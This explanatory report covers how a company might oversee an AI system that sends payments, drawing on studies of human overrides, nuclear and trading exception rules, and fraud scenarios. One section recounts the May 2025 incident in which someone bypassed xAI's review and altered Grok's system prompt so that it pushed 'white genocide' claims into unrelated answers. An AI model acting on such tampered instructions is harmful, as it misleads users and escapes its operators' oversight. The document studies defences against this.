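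That example also shows that a planned change can do harm. The plan covered the vendor's own system but not the alarm system that depended on it. Schnurr also points out that providers choose how broad to make their first assessment. A broad assessment spares their customers a lot of repeated work, but it could let through changes that nobody has examined closely. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or gave input to the series that includes the paper. The conclusions are Schnurr's own, but companies like these would benefit from generous allowances for planned changes.

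### The change to Grok's instructions

In May 2025, someone made an unapproved change to the system prompt of Grok, a widely used chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions on the social network X. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with each question. xAI dated the change to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and said, according to IT-Online, that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

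People who had asked about unrelated topics began to get answers about claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites a question about a baseball player's salary. SpaceDaily reports that another user had asked how many times HBO had changed its name.

The answers appeared under Grok's name, so users had no way to tell that someone had tampered with it. When a user asked why it kept raising the subject, Grok replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence, but in this case xAI confirmed that the instruction existed, while denying authorising it.

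The behaviour stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of the answers. Platformer reports that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. The company then said somebody had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved.

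xAI reversed the change and announced remedies. It said it was publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to ensure that employees couldn't alter the prompt without a review.

The promise of extra checks addresses what went wrong, since someone got around xAI's existing review. But xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025), so its controls were still too weak three months later. Publishing the prompts is less useful against this kind of tampering, because someone who can avoid the internal review can also leave the public copy unchanged, and readers on GitHub can't check which prompt is running on X.

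There is little public evidence on whether the remedies worked. The Decoder reports that Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, and that xAI didn't clarify whether this was related to the 14 May change. An outsider can't tell without knowing which instructions were in force when Grok gave the answer. The Decoder also reports that xAI reversed prompt changes after racist responses. Even a review that nobody can bypass might approve a bad prompt, so each change also needs a test on ordinary questions, such as the one about HBO.

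Our company could protect itself more directly by keeping an approved copy of the AI system's instructions, having separate software compare it with the live version every minute, and holding all payments if the two differ.

### When the right answer is obvious

Limits on editing can seem absurd to the operator. Suppose the AI system reads an invoice for 1,000 as 10,000. The operator can see the right amount, but if she isn't allowed to enter it, she has to block the payment, which costs 200. If this happens forty times a month, the company spends 8,000 on mistakes she could have corrected in seconds. Tallam argues that indiscriminate blocking destroys an agent's usefulness, but has not tested the design on live agents. The ISACA article also warns that controls that intervene too aggressively reduce users' trust.

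A ban might not even prevent free editing. After a block, someone still has to pay the supplier, perhaps by typing the details into the bank's website. That person may be able to enter any amount and any account, and the company's own software no longer checks what they enter.

Honest mistakes are not a convincing reason for a ban either. A bad payment costs as much as fifty blocks, so free editing is cheaper unless more than one edit in fifty loses the full amount. A careful operator can probably keep errors below that rate. If the payment is a freelancer's monthly income and the company counts the freelancer's losses, a block costs 1,000 and free editing is cheaper up to one bad edit in ten. But these figures apply only if bad edits are accidents. Once fraudsters discover that the operator can redirect a payment, they'll bring the operator cases they want changed, and the share of bad edits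 could rise quickly.

The company can avoid most of the cost without letting operators edit outputs freely. The operator could propose the right amount and a colleague could confirm it against the invoice. Each case would then cost 25, including 20 for the colleague's time and the cost of an hour's delay, and the monthly total would be 1,000 instead of 8,000. If the same correction keeps coming up, the company could write a procedure in which the software copies the amount from the purchase order and the operator confirms that it matches the invoice. If the procedure costs 3,000 to build and test and saves about 25 each time, it would recover its cost in three months. Finding out why the AI system misreads amounts would be better still.

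If a correction is too rare to justify a procedure, the operator can block the payment or ask a colleague to confirm the change. The exception procedure has to cover corrections that are too urgent to wait for a colleague. Whether the company should ever go further and let her edit payments alone depends partly on how often people's own corrections are right, which researchers have measured.

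## What happens when people change outputs at their own discretion

Researchers have studied how often people are right when they overrule a machine, looking at managers who ignored a hiring test, judges who overrode a risk score and planners who adjusted sales forecasts. In most of these studies, overrides made results worse on average, but some people and some kinds of override improved on the machine's results.

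Most of this research is older than today's AI systems. It covers scores and forecasts from systems much simpler than a language model, and a person usually received the output as advice and made every final decision.

### Overruling a score

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could still hire whomever they liked. People hired with the test's help stayed in the job about 25% longer than those hired without it.

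The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red one while a yellow or green one went unhired. Across 445 managers and 91,000 hires, managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed about 6% less time, a difference of about six days for the typical worker, who stayed 99 days. If managers had made exceptions only when they had learnt something useful in an interview, those who made more exceptions should instead have ended up with better workers. Firms made up of the tenth of managers who made the fewest exceptions would have kept workers about 15% longer than firms made up of those who made the most.

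One innocent explanation is that the green applicants had turned the job down. Hoffman and colleagues couldn't see job offers, but the result held when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs. They also found that green applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. The gap with yellow applicants was only 4%, too small to be sure of.

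The researchers had figures on output per hour for about a quarter of the workers, and found no sign that managers' exceptions raised it, as they might have if managers were choosing people who left sooner but worked faster. However, managers did not receive discretion at random, and the jobs were simple ones that people did alone. The managers also didn't usually supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's judgement may be more valuable in skilled work.

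Bail judges have more training than most hiring managers, but most of the judges in one study were no better at overriding an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm used each defendant's record to predict whether they would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They released more than half of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

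A judge who simply wants to release more people than the algorithm recommends hasn't necessarily misjudged anyone. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have misbehaved if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Their measure is

Δ = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm)

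where *M* is the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again. A positive Δ means that the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate.

On average, Δ was 2.4 percentage points, which is about 15% more misconduct. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. The comparison is fair to the judges because the law in that city allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct. It would be less fair to a manager who has several goals when the algorithm predicts only one of them.

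### Rules and second signatures

The managers and judges had wide discretion. An organisation might try to prevent bad overrides by requiring a supervisor's approval or by writing a rule for when to override. The US federal probation system has tried both.

One probation system uses a risk tool to assess people who have left prison or are on probation. The tool scores each person on 15 factors and puts them in one of four levels, and officers supervise people at higher levels more closely. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) studied 259,571 of these assessments. Officers changed the level in 10.6% of cases, nearly always upward. Some changes followed a written policy, such as one for people convicted of sex offences. Others were at the officer's discretion and needed a written justification. A supervisor had to approve every change.

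The researchers checked whether the new levels predicted arrests over the next two years better than the old ones. They measured accuracy as the chance that the tool ranks a randomly chosen person who was later arrested above one who wasn't. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5.

| Reason for the override | People | Accuracy of the original level | Accuracy of the new level |
|---|---|---|---|
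| Sex-offence policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The sex-offence policy did more damage than the officers' own judgement. It moved 93% of the people it covered into the highest level, which made the level almost useless for predicting which of them were likely to be arrested. An approved procedure is therefore not always safer than discretion. Because a procedure repeats the same mistake every time, the company has to test it on past cases before using it. However, the policy may have been meant to prevent rare and very serious crimes, while the study counted arrests for any offence.

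The discretionary overrides evidently reduced accuracy even when supervisors approved them. A second person who reads the same file and has the same worries will often agree with the first. At our company, the colleague who confirms a corrected amount has an easier job, because he can check it against the invoice.

Excessive caution doesn't fully explain these results. Cohen and colleagues also summarise a Canadian study by Guay and Parent, in which 144 of 237 overrides lowered the person's risk level, and accuracy still fell. They describe another study, of 11,008 young people in Ohio, in which the fall in accuracy was not statistically significant. So the harm from overrides varies between settings.

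### When people know something useful

The best and worst bail judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. According to Angelova and colleagues, the difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and financial resources. The worse judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race.

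The worse judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which somebody on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates. An operator who has just released a fraudulent payment may similarly start refusing legitimate ones.

Probation officers' most common reason for a discretionary override was a substance abuse problem, which they cited in about a quarter of the cases with a recorded reason. The tool already scores substance abuse, so an officer who raises the level for that reason may be counting it twice.

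An operator who phones the supplier and hears that it hasn't changed banks has learnt a fact that wasn't in the AI system's data. A feeling that the invoice looks odd may come from details the system has already processed. That feeling is a good enough reason to hold the payment while she calls, but a poor reason to change the payment.

Experts may sometimes be right to depart from a standard recommendation. Angelova and colleagues cite a finding by Finkelstein and others that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. But they also cite a study of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which Abaluck and others found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines.

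The strongest evidence for discretion comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), in which De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect need investigation. Because of a technical fault, the software sometimes showed them the wrong score. The workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and other records, which may have helped them notice the errors. The workers resisted many bad scores, but this doesn't by itself show that children were safer.

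Professionals don't always catch an AI system's mistakes. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. One possible reason for the difference is that the radiologists were judging the same image as the AI system, while the call workers had other information to compare the score with.

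People can also improve on a system's outputs when it has little data. In a field experiment published in 2020, Kesavan and Kushwaha studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a tool's recommendations about what to stock. The overrides reduced profit overall, but increased it for products whose sales were still growing, where a merchant may know about demand that hasn't yet appeared in past sales. For mature and declining products, the overrides reduced profit. For our company, the equivalent of a growing product might be a new supplier with no payment history.

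### Why the trigger matters

The call workers and the judges may not have differed much in skill. Overrides are more likely to help when people use them in cases the machine often gets wrong.

Suppose our operator recognises 80% of bad payments but also mistakes 5% of good payments for bad ones. One payment in 1,000 is bad overall, compared with one in 20 when the payee check returns "no match". The table shows what happens if she reviews 10,000 payments from the overall pool and 10,000 "no match" payments, acting on her judgement alone.

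| | Ordinary payments | Payments with "no match" |
|---|---|---|
| Bad payments she recognises | 8 of 10 | 400 of 500 |
| Good payments she mistakes for bad | About 500 | 475 |
| Loss she prevents | 80,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Cost of her mistakes if she blocks | About 100,000 | 95,000 |
| Cost of her mistakes if she redirects the money | About 5,000,000 | 4,750,000 |

Most of her interventions on ordinary payments are mistakes, and even blocking costs more than it saves. After a "no match", she is no more skilled, but blocking saves much more than it costs.

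Redirecting the money loses more than it saves in both cases, because each mistake sends a good payment of 10,000 to the wrong account. The last row assumes that none of this money comes back. Some of it would, but after a "no match" about 98% would have to come back for redirecting to cost as little as blocking. So a company can reasonably trust someone to block payments without also trusting them to redirect payments.

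### Large and small changes

If people insist on changing a machine's output, one compromise is to let them change it only a little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) by asking people to predict students' standardised test scores, using either a statistical model or their own forecasts. Many people avoided the imperfect model when they couldn't change its forecasts. They were much more willing to use it when they could adjust each forecast by a few points, and they made better predictions as a result. How far they could adjust it made little difference to their choice.

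The benefit came mainly from getting people to use the model. It doesn't show that their small adjustments improved its forecasts. This argument for limited adjustments is weaker for our operator, because the AI system processes the invoices whether or not she wants to use it. Allowing limited adjustments might still help persuade a finance director who would otherwise refuse to buy such a system.

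In a study published in 2009, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies where planners could adjust the computer's figure. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more than small ones, and small ones often made it worse. A planner who makes a large change probably has a definite reason, such as a sales promotion that the software doesn't include. Someone who moves a forecast from 1,000 to 1,020 may have no particular reason.

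A cap on the size of changes limits the damage from bad adjustments but may also prevent the most useful ones. Whether the cap is worthwhile depends on how much a large mistake costs. A sales planner's large mistake leaves the company with unsold stock, whereas an operator who badly misjudges a payment can lose the whole sum.

It is easy to cap changes to the amount of a payment. If the operator may change a payment of 10,000 by at most 2%, her worst mistake costs 200, the same as the cost of wrongly blocking the payment. She would send any larger change to a colleague, with her reason for it. But a cap makes no sense for an account number, since changing one digit can send all the money to the wrong place.

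The direction of a change can also matter. Fildes and colleagues found that planners who lowered a forecast were more likely to improve it than those who raised it, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales. In our example, the company might let the operator reduce amounts but not increase them, because the supplier will soon ask for the rest if she pays too little but has less reason to mention an overpayment.

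### Incentives and feedback

An operator can have good information and still use it for the wrong purpose. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment in which professionals' own preferences affected whom they chose, with or without AI. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the experiment in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

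Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if they chose well. Some worked alone, while others saw grades from one of two AI systems. The "fair" system ignored gender and nationality. The "generic" system used both, and gave better grades to men and Germans.

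The professionals followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one. The grades influenced their choices, but even when the grades clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Professionals without AI slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic one. The fair AI did not remove their nationality bias.

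EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, since the overseers did not reject the biased advice or leave the fair advice alone. It is weaker evidence that people should follow AI grades more often. Most participants would have earned more by always following them, but the researchers trained the AI on the results of the same applicants it graded and did not test it on a separate group. A real employer's AI system would not have a new applicant's results to train on.

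In follow-up interviews, participants wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and more feedback on how their decisions had turned out. Only 13 people took part, but their request makes sense, because a hiring manager who never hears why people left can repeat the same mistake for years. Our operator should hear what happened to each payment she released or changed, including the ones that went well, because hearing only about frauds may make her too cautious.

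The interviewees also tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair, so guidance from the employer would make their decisions fairer only if the guidance itself was fair.

A recommendation can change these incentives. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases where judges received a recommendation with cases where they didn't. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice may expect less blame if the person commits a crime.

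More public pressure doesn't necessarily improve overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges who faced a competitive election. Just before the vote, they became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal afterwards. Misconduct rates barely changed. The judges were responding to how a decision would look, which suggests that a company shouldn't expect better overrides just from watching its operator more closely.

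### The outcomes nobody sees

It is hard to tell whether an override was right, because the override often hides what would have happened without it. If a judge detains someone, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of them misbehave, a rate of 20%. The algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people. Ten of those 70 misbehaved. The other ten people the algorithm would have released are in jail, so the court's records can't show whether they would have misbehaved. If none of them would have, the algorithm's rate is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. If all of them would have, it is 20 out of 80, or 25%. So the judge could be much worse than the algorithm or somewhat better.

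When Angelova and colleagues assumed the best and then the worst about how everyone in detention would have behaved if released, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

The researchers narrowed this down using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. If one judge releases nearly everyone below a certain risk score, that judge's cases show how such defendants behave when free. Where no judge released all of them, the researchers looked at how misconduct changed with judges' release rates and extended the trend to 100%. The finding that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm depends on this extension, although other ways of drawing the trend gave similar results. Even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to rate any particular judge reliably.

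An override can also change the outcome it was meant to predict. Suppose a probation officer correctly sees that someone is dangerous and moves him to a higher risk level. Closer supervision then keeps him out of trouble, and the officer looks wrong in the records. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation for their results because 15% of the people with overrides were arrested whether they are sorted by the old levels or the new ones. But sorting the same people differently can't change how many of them were arrested. Their study is good evidence that the new levels predicted arrests badly, but weaker evidence that the officers misjudged people.

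Our company has the same problem with blocked payments. Suppose the operator blocks 100 payments and 30 suppliers complain. The company can't assume the other 70 were frauds, because some honest suppliers may have given up or not noticed yet. It can't release suspicious payments just to see what happens, but it can pick some of the blocked payments at random and phone the suppliers on their known numbers to ask whether the invoices were real.

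### From recommendations to live payments

The AI system at our company sends payments itself, whereas the algorithms in these studies mostly gave advice. The hiring managers and judges had to decide every case, including thousands in which the algorithm was probably right. Our operator sees mainly payments that set off a trigger. Most judges did worse than an algorithm across all their cases, but this doesn't show that she would do worse than the AI system on the payments she sees. The hotline study is closer to her situation, because the score there was sometimes plainly wrong.

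The studies also provide more evidence about replacing a decision than about stopping one. A judge who overrides a recommendation to release someone puts that person in jail, and a manager who rejects an applicant rated green hires someone else. Neither can hold the case for four hours. So the evidence supports limits on modifying outputs more strongly than limits on pausing them.

In other ways the studies may understate the risks of free editing. Judges and managers chose between a few options, while someone who can type an account number could enter any of billions of wrong ones. Fraudsters also study a manager's weaknesses in order to steal from the firm, which job applicants don't usually do, though they may exaggerate in an interview.

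Language models add another difficulty because, unlike a risk score from one to six, they can explain in fluent sentences why a payment is fine, and the operator may find this persuasive even when it is wrong. In Anthropic's test of its coding agent, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command, which shows how easily people miss a problem in a current system's proposals. The test didn't measure how good their corrections would have been. The older studies mostly measured the opposite mistake, interfering when the machine was right. The same operator could easily make both mistakes, approving bad payments when bored and changing good ones when worried.

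On this evidence, our company shouldn't let the operator redirect payments alone. Letting her correct misread amounts is more promising, because the invoice shows the correct amount and the company could test her accuracy before letting her work alone. During the trial, she would enter each correction and a colleague would check it before the payment left, so her mistakes would cost almost nothing. If she made 150 corrections without an error, the company could be fairly confident that her true error rate was below one in fifty, the level at which free editing becomes cheaper than blocking. At forty misread amounts a month, that would take about four months. But the trial would test only for honest mistakes, because an operator who planned to steal would behave well while a colleague was checking.

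## Acting when no approved procedure fits

An exception procedure sets out how staff may act outside the approved procedures. Our company tests its procedures on last year's invoices, so they mostly cover last year's kinds of problem. Sooner or later the operator will face something new, and the authority table won't permit what seems necessary. Without an exception procedure, she must either let the harm happen or break the rules and hope her manager agrees afterwards.

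A badly written emergency exception would undo all the other limits, because anyone who wanted to send money to a new account could call the transfer an emergency. American nuclear regulation and European trading regulation both contain written exceptions to strict rules, and they deal with this risk differently.

### The nuclear rule

An American nuclear plant's licence comes with technical specifications, which set operating limits and tell staff what to do if equipment fails. In the early 1980s, staff couldn't legally depart from these specifications under any circumstances. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed an exception after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. According to NRC (1982), the crew there had needed to shut off some tanks of emergency cooling water to keep nitrogen gas out of the reactor core. The specifications prohibited this because nobody had foreseen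 the need when the plant was licensed.

Under US regulations, a nuclear plant may take reasonable action that departs from its licence in an emergency if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety (10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y), current eCFR text). This applies only when no action within the licence that would protect people adequately is "immediately apparent". The crew must therefore use such an action if they can see one, but they don't have to search the manuals for it during the emergency.

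A licensed senior operator, at minimum, must approve the departure before anyone carries it out. Commissioner Gilinsky had argued for this in 1982, saying that ordinary operators were not trained in the reasons for the specifications. Someone who knows why a limit exists can better judge when it no longer serves its purpose.

The NRC's later reading of the rule gives more weight to rank. *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft guidance document from the NRC, states that the decision passes to more senior managers if they are available, and that these managers need neither an operator's licence nor the senior operator's agreement. An industry template had required the plant's emergency director to get a senior operator's approval, which the NRC permits but doesn't require. The template seems safer when there is time to get approval, since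 a director may have the authority to depart from a limit without knowing its purpose.

The crew doesn't need the NRC's agreement. According to the 1982 proposal, requiring it would shift responsibility for safety from the plant to the regulator, and the NRC's staff on site might not be qualified to judge. But the plant has to notify the NRC and then send a written report, according to the NRC's reporting guidelines. The eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* shows that a newer set of licensing rules, Part 53, repeats the exception almost word for word. Plants under those rules have at most one hour to report a departure, according to the eCFR.

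The NRC expected plants to use the exception rarely and planned to review each use carefully. It would penalise a plant only if the action was unreasonable in the circumstances, which protects staff who make an honest mistake. But "unreasonable" is vague, and the 1982 document concedes that the proposal gave plants little guidance on which situations qualified and gave NRC staff no standards for deciding when to penalise a plant.

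Sometimes obeying a specification would force a plant into a pointless shutdown. The emergency exception doesn't cover these cases, so the plant has to ask the regulator not to enforce the specification, as NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* explains. This official route gives plants less reason to describe inconvenient cases as emergencies.

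### The trading rule

The European regulation that requires trading firms to have a kill function also requires them to block some orders automatically, such as unusually large ones. Under paragraph 6 of Article 15, *Pre-trade controls on order entry*, a firm may send a blocked order only as a temporary exception for a specific trade, in exceptional circumstances. Its risk management staff must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorise it.

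The exception applies only to the trade and does not change the limit. If a firm blocks orders for more than 200 million shares but has a good reason to sell 300 million, it can let that sale through, and the software will still stop the next order over the limit. At Citigroup, by contrast, one trader's click lifted every soft block on a basket of hundreds of orders.

According to the FCA Handbook's *Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, an exchange can also authorise an order above its own limits at a member's request, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. A very large order may therefore need permission from two organisations.

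| | Nuclear plant | Trading firm |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | An emergency, with no adequate action within the licence immediately apparent | Exceptional circumstances |
| Who decides | A senior operator or someone above them | Risk management verifies; a designated person authorises |
| What it covers | Any reasonable action immediately needed to protect the public | One specific trade |
| How long it lasts | No stated limit | Temporary |
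| Who outside must know | The NRC | Nobody, under this paragraph |

A rule like this works only if the firm knows who is in charge of each block. Lewis's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* reports that some of the ten trading firms the FCA reviewed weren't clear about this. In such a firm, a trader in a hurry could ask whichever manager was most likely to agree.

### Why letting more through needs a second person

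Article 15 makes trading much easier to stop than to restart. The firm's software must automatically block an order if the trader doesn't have permission to trade that product. It must also switch off a trading system that has repeated the same strategy a set number of times. The system then stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

Our company has good reason to copy this, because a wrongful refusal costs it far less than a wrongful release. It can let the operator, without asking anyone, stop more than the authority table allows. Suppose she suspects somebody has stolen the purchasing clerk's login and wants to hold everything he has entered, which the table doesn't cover. Under the exception procedure, she could hold it for an hour and tell the finance director at once. If she is wrong and the hold catches 20 good payments, her mistake costs 100.

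Two people should have to approve an exception that lets a payment through. If a fraudster's story would fool one employee in ten, two employees who judged it independently would both believe it only once in a hundred tries. To keep their judgements independent, the second person should check a fact, such as whether the goods have arrived.

The nuclear rule lets one senior operator approve a departure, whether it shuts something off or keeps it running. A reactor's fuel goes on producing heat after shutdown, so doing less isn't always safer, and waiting for another signature could also be dangerous. By contrast, if a trading firm doesn't send an order, the market stays as it was. The case for letting people stop a system freely therefore depends on whether stopping leaves it in a safe state.

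### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and the reactor began losing cooling water. About two minutes into the accident the pressure dropped sharply, and two large pumps automatically started adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute.

The operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor that keeps its cooling water under pressure. The level was rising, partly because the water was getting hotter and expanding, but they took the rise to mean that the reactor had plenty of water. They feared the whole system would fill up, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the core was then uncovered for long periods and severely damaged. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open,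 if the operators hadn't cut back the flow.

The pump was protecting the reactor, so turning it down allowed the harm, even though this looked as cautious as holding a payment. Our company could make the same mistake. If the operator switches off the payee check because it keeps returning false alarms, she stops a check but releases payments. The company should therefore classify each override by its effect on the money, and treat switching off a check as a release that needs a second person.

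*TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, argues that the operators made errors only after the plant had gone beyond the conditions its designers understood. It rejects the explanation that staff caused the accident by improvising when they should have trusted the machine. The commission's account partly supports the post, since it describes operators conditioned to maintain a specified water level. They were following the approved understanding of the plant in a situation it didn't fit.

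If so, the NRC's later exception wouldn't have saved the core. An exception helps people who know the normal rules don't fit, as with the nitrogen tanks. The operators who cut back the pumps saw no conflict with their training, so they had no reason to ask for an exception.

### Procedures that start from symptoms

One remedy is to write procedures that don't depend on a correct diagnosis. Lochbaum (2016) explains in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* that, before the accident, workers had to diagnose a problem to know which steps to take. Even when the diagnosis was right, the procedures helped little if the equipment they needed was out of order.

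After the accident, the industry moved to procedures based on symptoms, or on functions the plant must maintain, such as cooling the core. When pressure falls, for example, the crew can follow steps that keep the core covered with water before they know whether the cause is a stuck valve or a broken pipe.

All four American reactor manufacturers reanalysed possible accidents and submitted new guidelines, according to the NRC's *Task I.C*, and the NRC published its final guidance on writing emergency procedures in September 1982. It is less clear how much this reduced mistakes. The NRC's planning documents contain an estimate that better procedures would cut staff errors by 30%, but this was an unmeasured assumption used to weigh costs against benefits.

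Most of our company's authority table already starts from symptoms the operator can see, such as "The payee check returns 'no match'." A diagnosis, such as "a fraudster has broken into the supplier's mailbox," might take her days to confirm. If the table relied on diagnoses, she would meet far more cases that no procedure seemed to fit.

Different causes can produce the same symptoms, a concern that *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* raised about the new nuclear procedures. Invoices from three suppliers naming the same new account could mean fraud, or that the suppliers have hired the same factoring company, a business that collects invoices on behalf of others. Stopping the payments is a sensible first step in both cases because it does little harm and gives someone time to find out which it is. Symptoms are a poorer guide when one possible cause requires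 stopping and another requires carrying on.

### A payment during a flood

Suppose a river floods the town where our company has a cold store. The mains power has failed, and the generator has enough diesel until midnight. After that, food worth 60,000 will spoil. At five o'clock a man rings from an unfamiliar mobile number. He says he owns the company's usual fuel supplier and can deliver tonight, but wants 10,000 in advance. He says the flood has closed his bank, and gives the number of an account at another one.

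No approved procedure fits. The supplier's office is under water, so nobody answers its usual phone number. The operator can't pay the account on record while that bank is closed. Only the purchasing clerk can enter a new account number, and he is cut off and has no phone. Everything the caller says is plausible, but a fraudster who had read about the flood could say the same.

Let *p* be the probability that the caller is a fraudster, *H* the 10,000 and *S* the 60,000. If he is a fraudster, the food spoils whether or not the company pays, so paying adds an expected loss of *pH*. If he is genuine, refusing costs the company the food, an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*S*. Paying is cheaper when

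*p* < *S*/(*S* + *H*)

With these figures, the company should pay in a real emergency even if the caller is probably a fraudster, as long as the probability of fraud is below about 86%. For an ordinary payment, where refusing costs 200, the limit is about 2%. This difference explains why fraudsters like to invent emergencies.

The calculation assumes that the emergency is real and that the company has no better option, so the finance director should check both before he pays anyone. The emergency is easy to confirm because it is at the company's own warehouse, where the manager can read the fuel gauge. If the caller had said instead that his own business would collapse without the money by six, nobody at the company could have checked.

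The director then looks for a solution within the rules, as a nuclear crew must. He might buy diesel from another supplier that the company has paid before, or send someone with a company card to a filling station. Suppose every other supplier has sold out and the roads to the filling stations are closed.

He can still make the exception much safer. He orders only enough fuel for one night, which costs 1,500, and agrees to pay when the tanker reaches the gate. When it arrives, the warehouse manager checks that it contains diesel and calls him. The director then authorises an instant transfer, and the driver unloads once the money arrives. A fraudster without a tanker would therefore get nothing. The operator prepared the payment, the manager checked the delivery and the director authorised the transfer, so none of them could have sent the money alone.

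The software should treat this as a one-off payment, so that the new account doesn't enter the supplier's record or count as safe for later invoices.

### Writing the exception procedure

The company can turn this into a general procedure with different terms for stopping more and for letting more through.

| Part | To stop more than the table allows | To let more through |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The operator suspects harm that no row covers | Serious harm is likely within hours, someone other than the person asking has confirmed it, and no approved procedure would prevent it |
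| Approver | The operator alone | The finance director, his deputy or the chief executive, after another employee has checked the facts |
| Scope | Payments she can define, such as everything one clerk has entered | One payment, no larger than the emergency requires |
| Expiry | One hour, unless the director extends it | The end of the same day, even if nobody has used it |
| Notice | The finance director, at once | The other two possible approvers, at once, and the supplier's usual contact when the phones work again |
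| Later review | Someone who took no part | Someone who took no part |

The condition is the hardest part to write. Under the ordinary nuclear exception, the plant's own staff decide whether they face an emergency. Under a separate exception for national security emergencies, only Congress or the president can establish that one exists. Our company can't wait for an outside authority, but it can at least require someone other than the person who wants the exception to confirm the emergency. The AI system shouldn't be able to start the procedure, because a fraudster's email might cause it to do so.

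The company has named three possible approvers in case one is unreachable. If each were unreachable a tenth of the time, and for unrelated reasons, all three would be unreachable only one time in 1,000. But a flood could make all three unreachable at once, so one of them should live in another town. If the operator still can't reach an approver, she can't send money to a new account, even if the food spoils. That could one day cost the company 60,000. But if she could pay strangers whenever no approver answered, a fraudster would only need to call at the right time.

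The rules can be more flexible for small corrections. If the AI system has read 1,000 as 10,000 and the supplier urgently needs the money, the company could let the operator pay the smaller amount on her own, up to 1,000 and only to the account on record. At worst, the company loses 1,000 to a business it knows.

### When exceptions become routine

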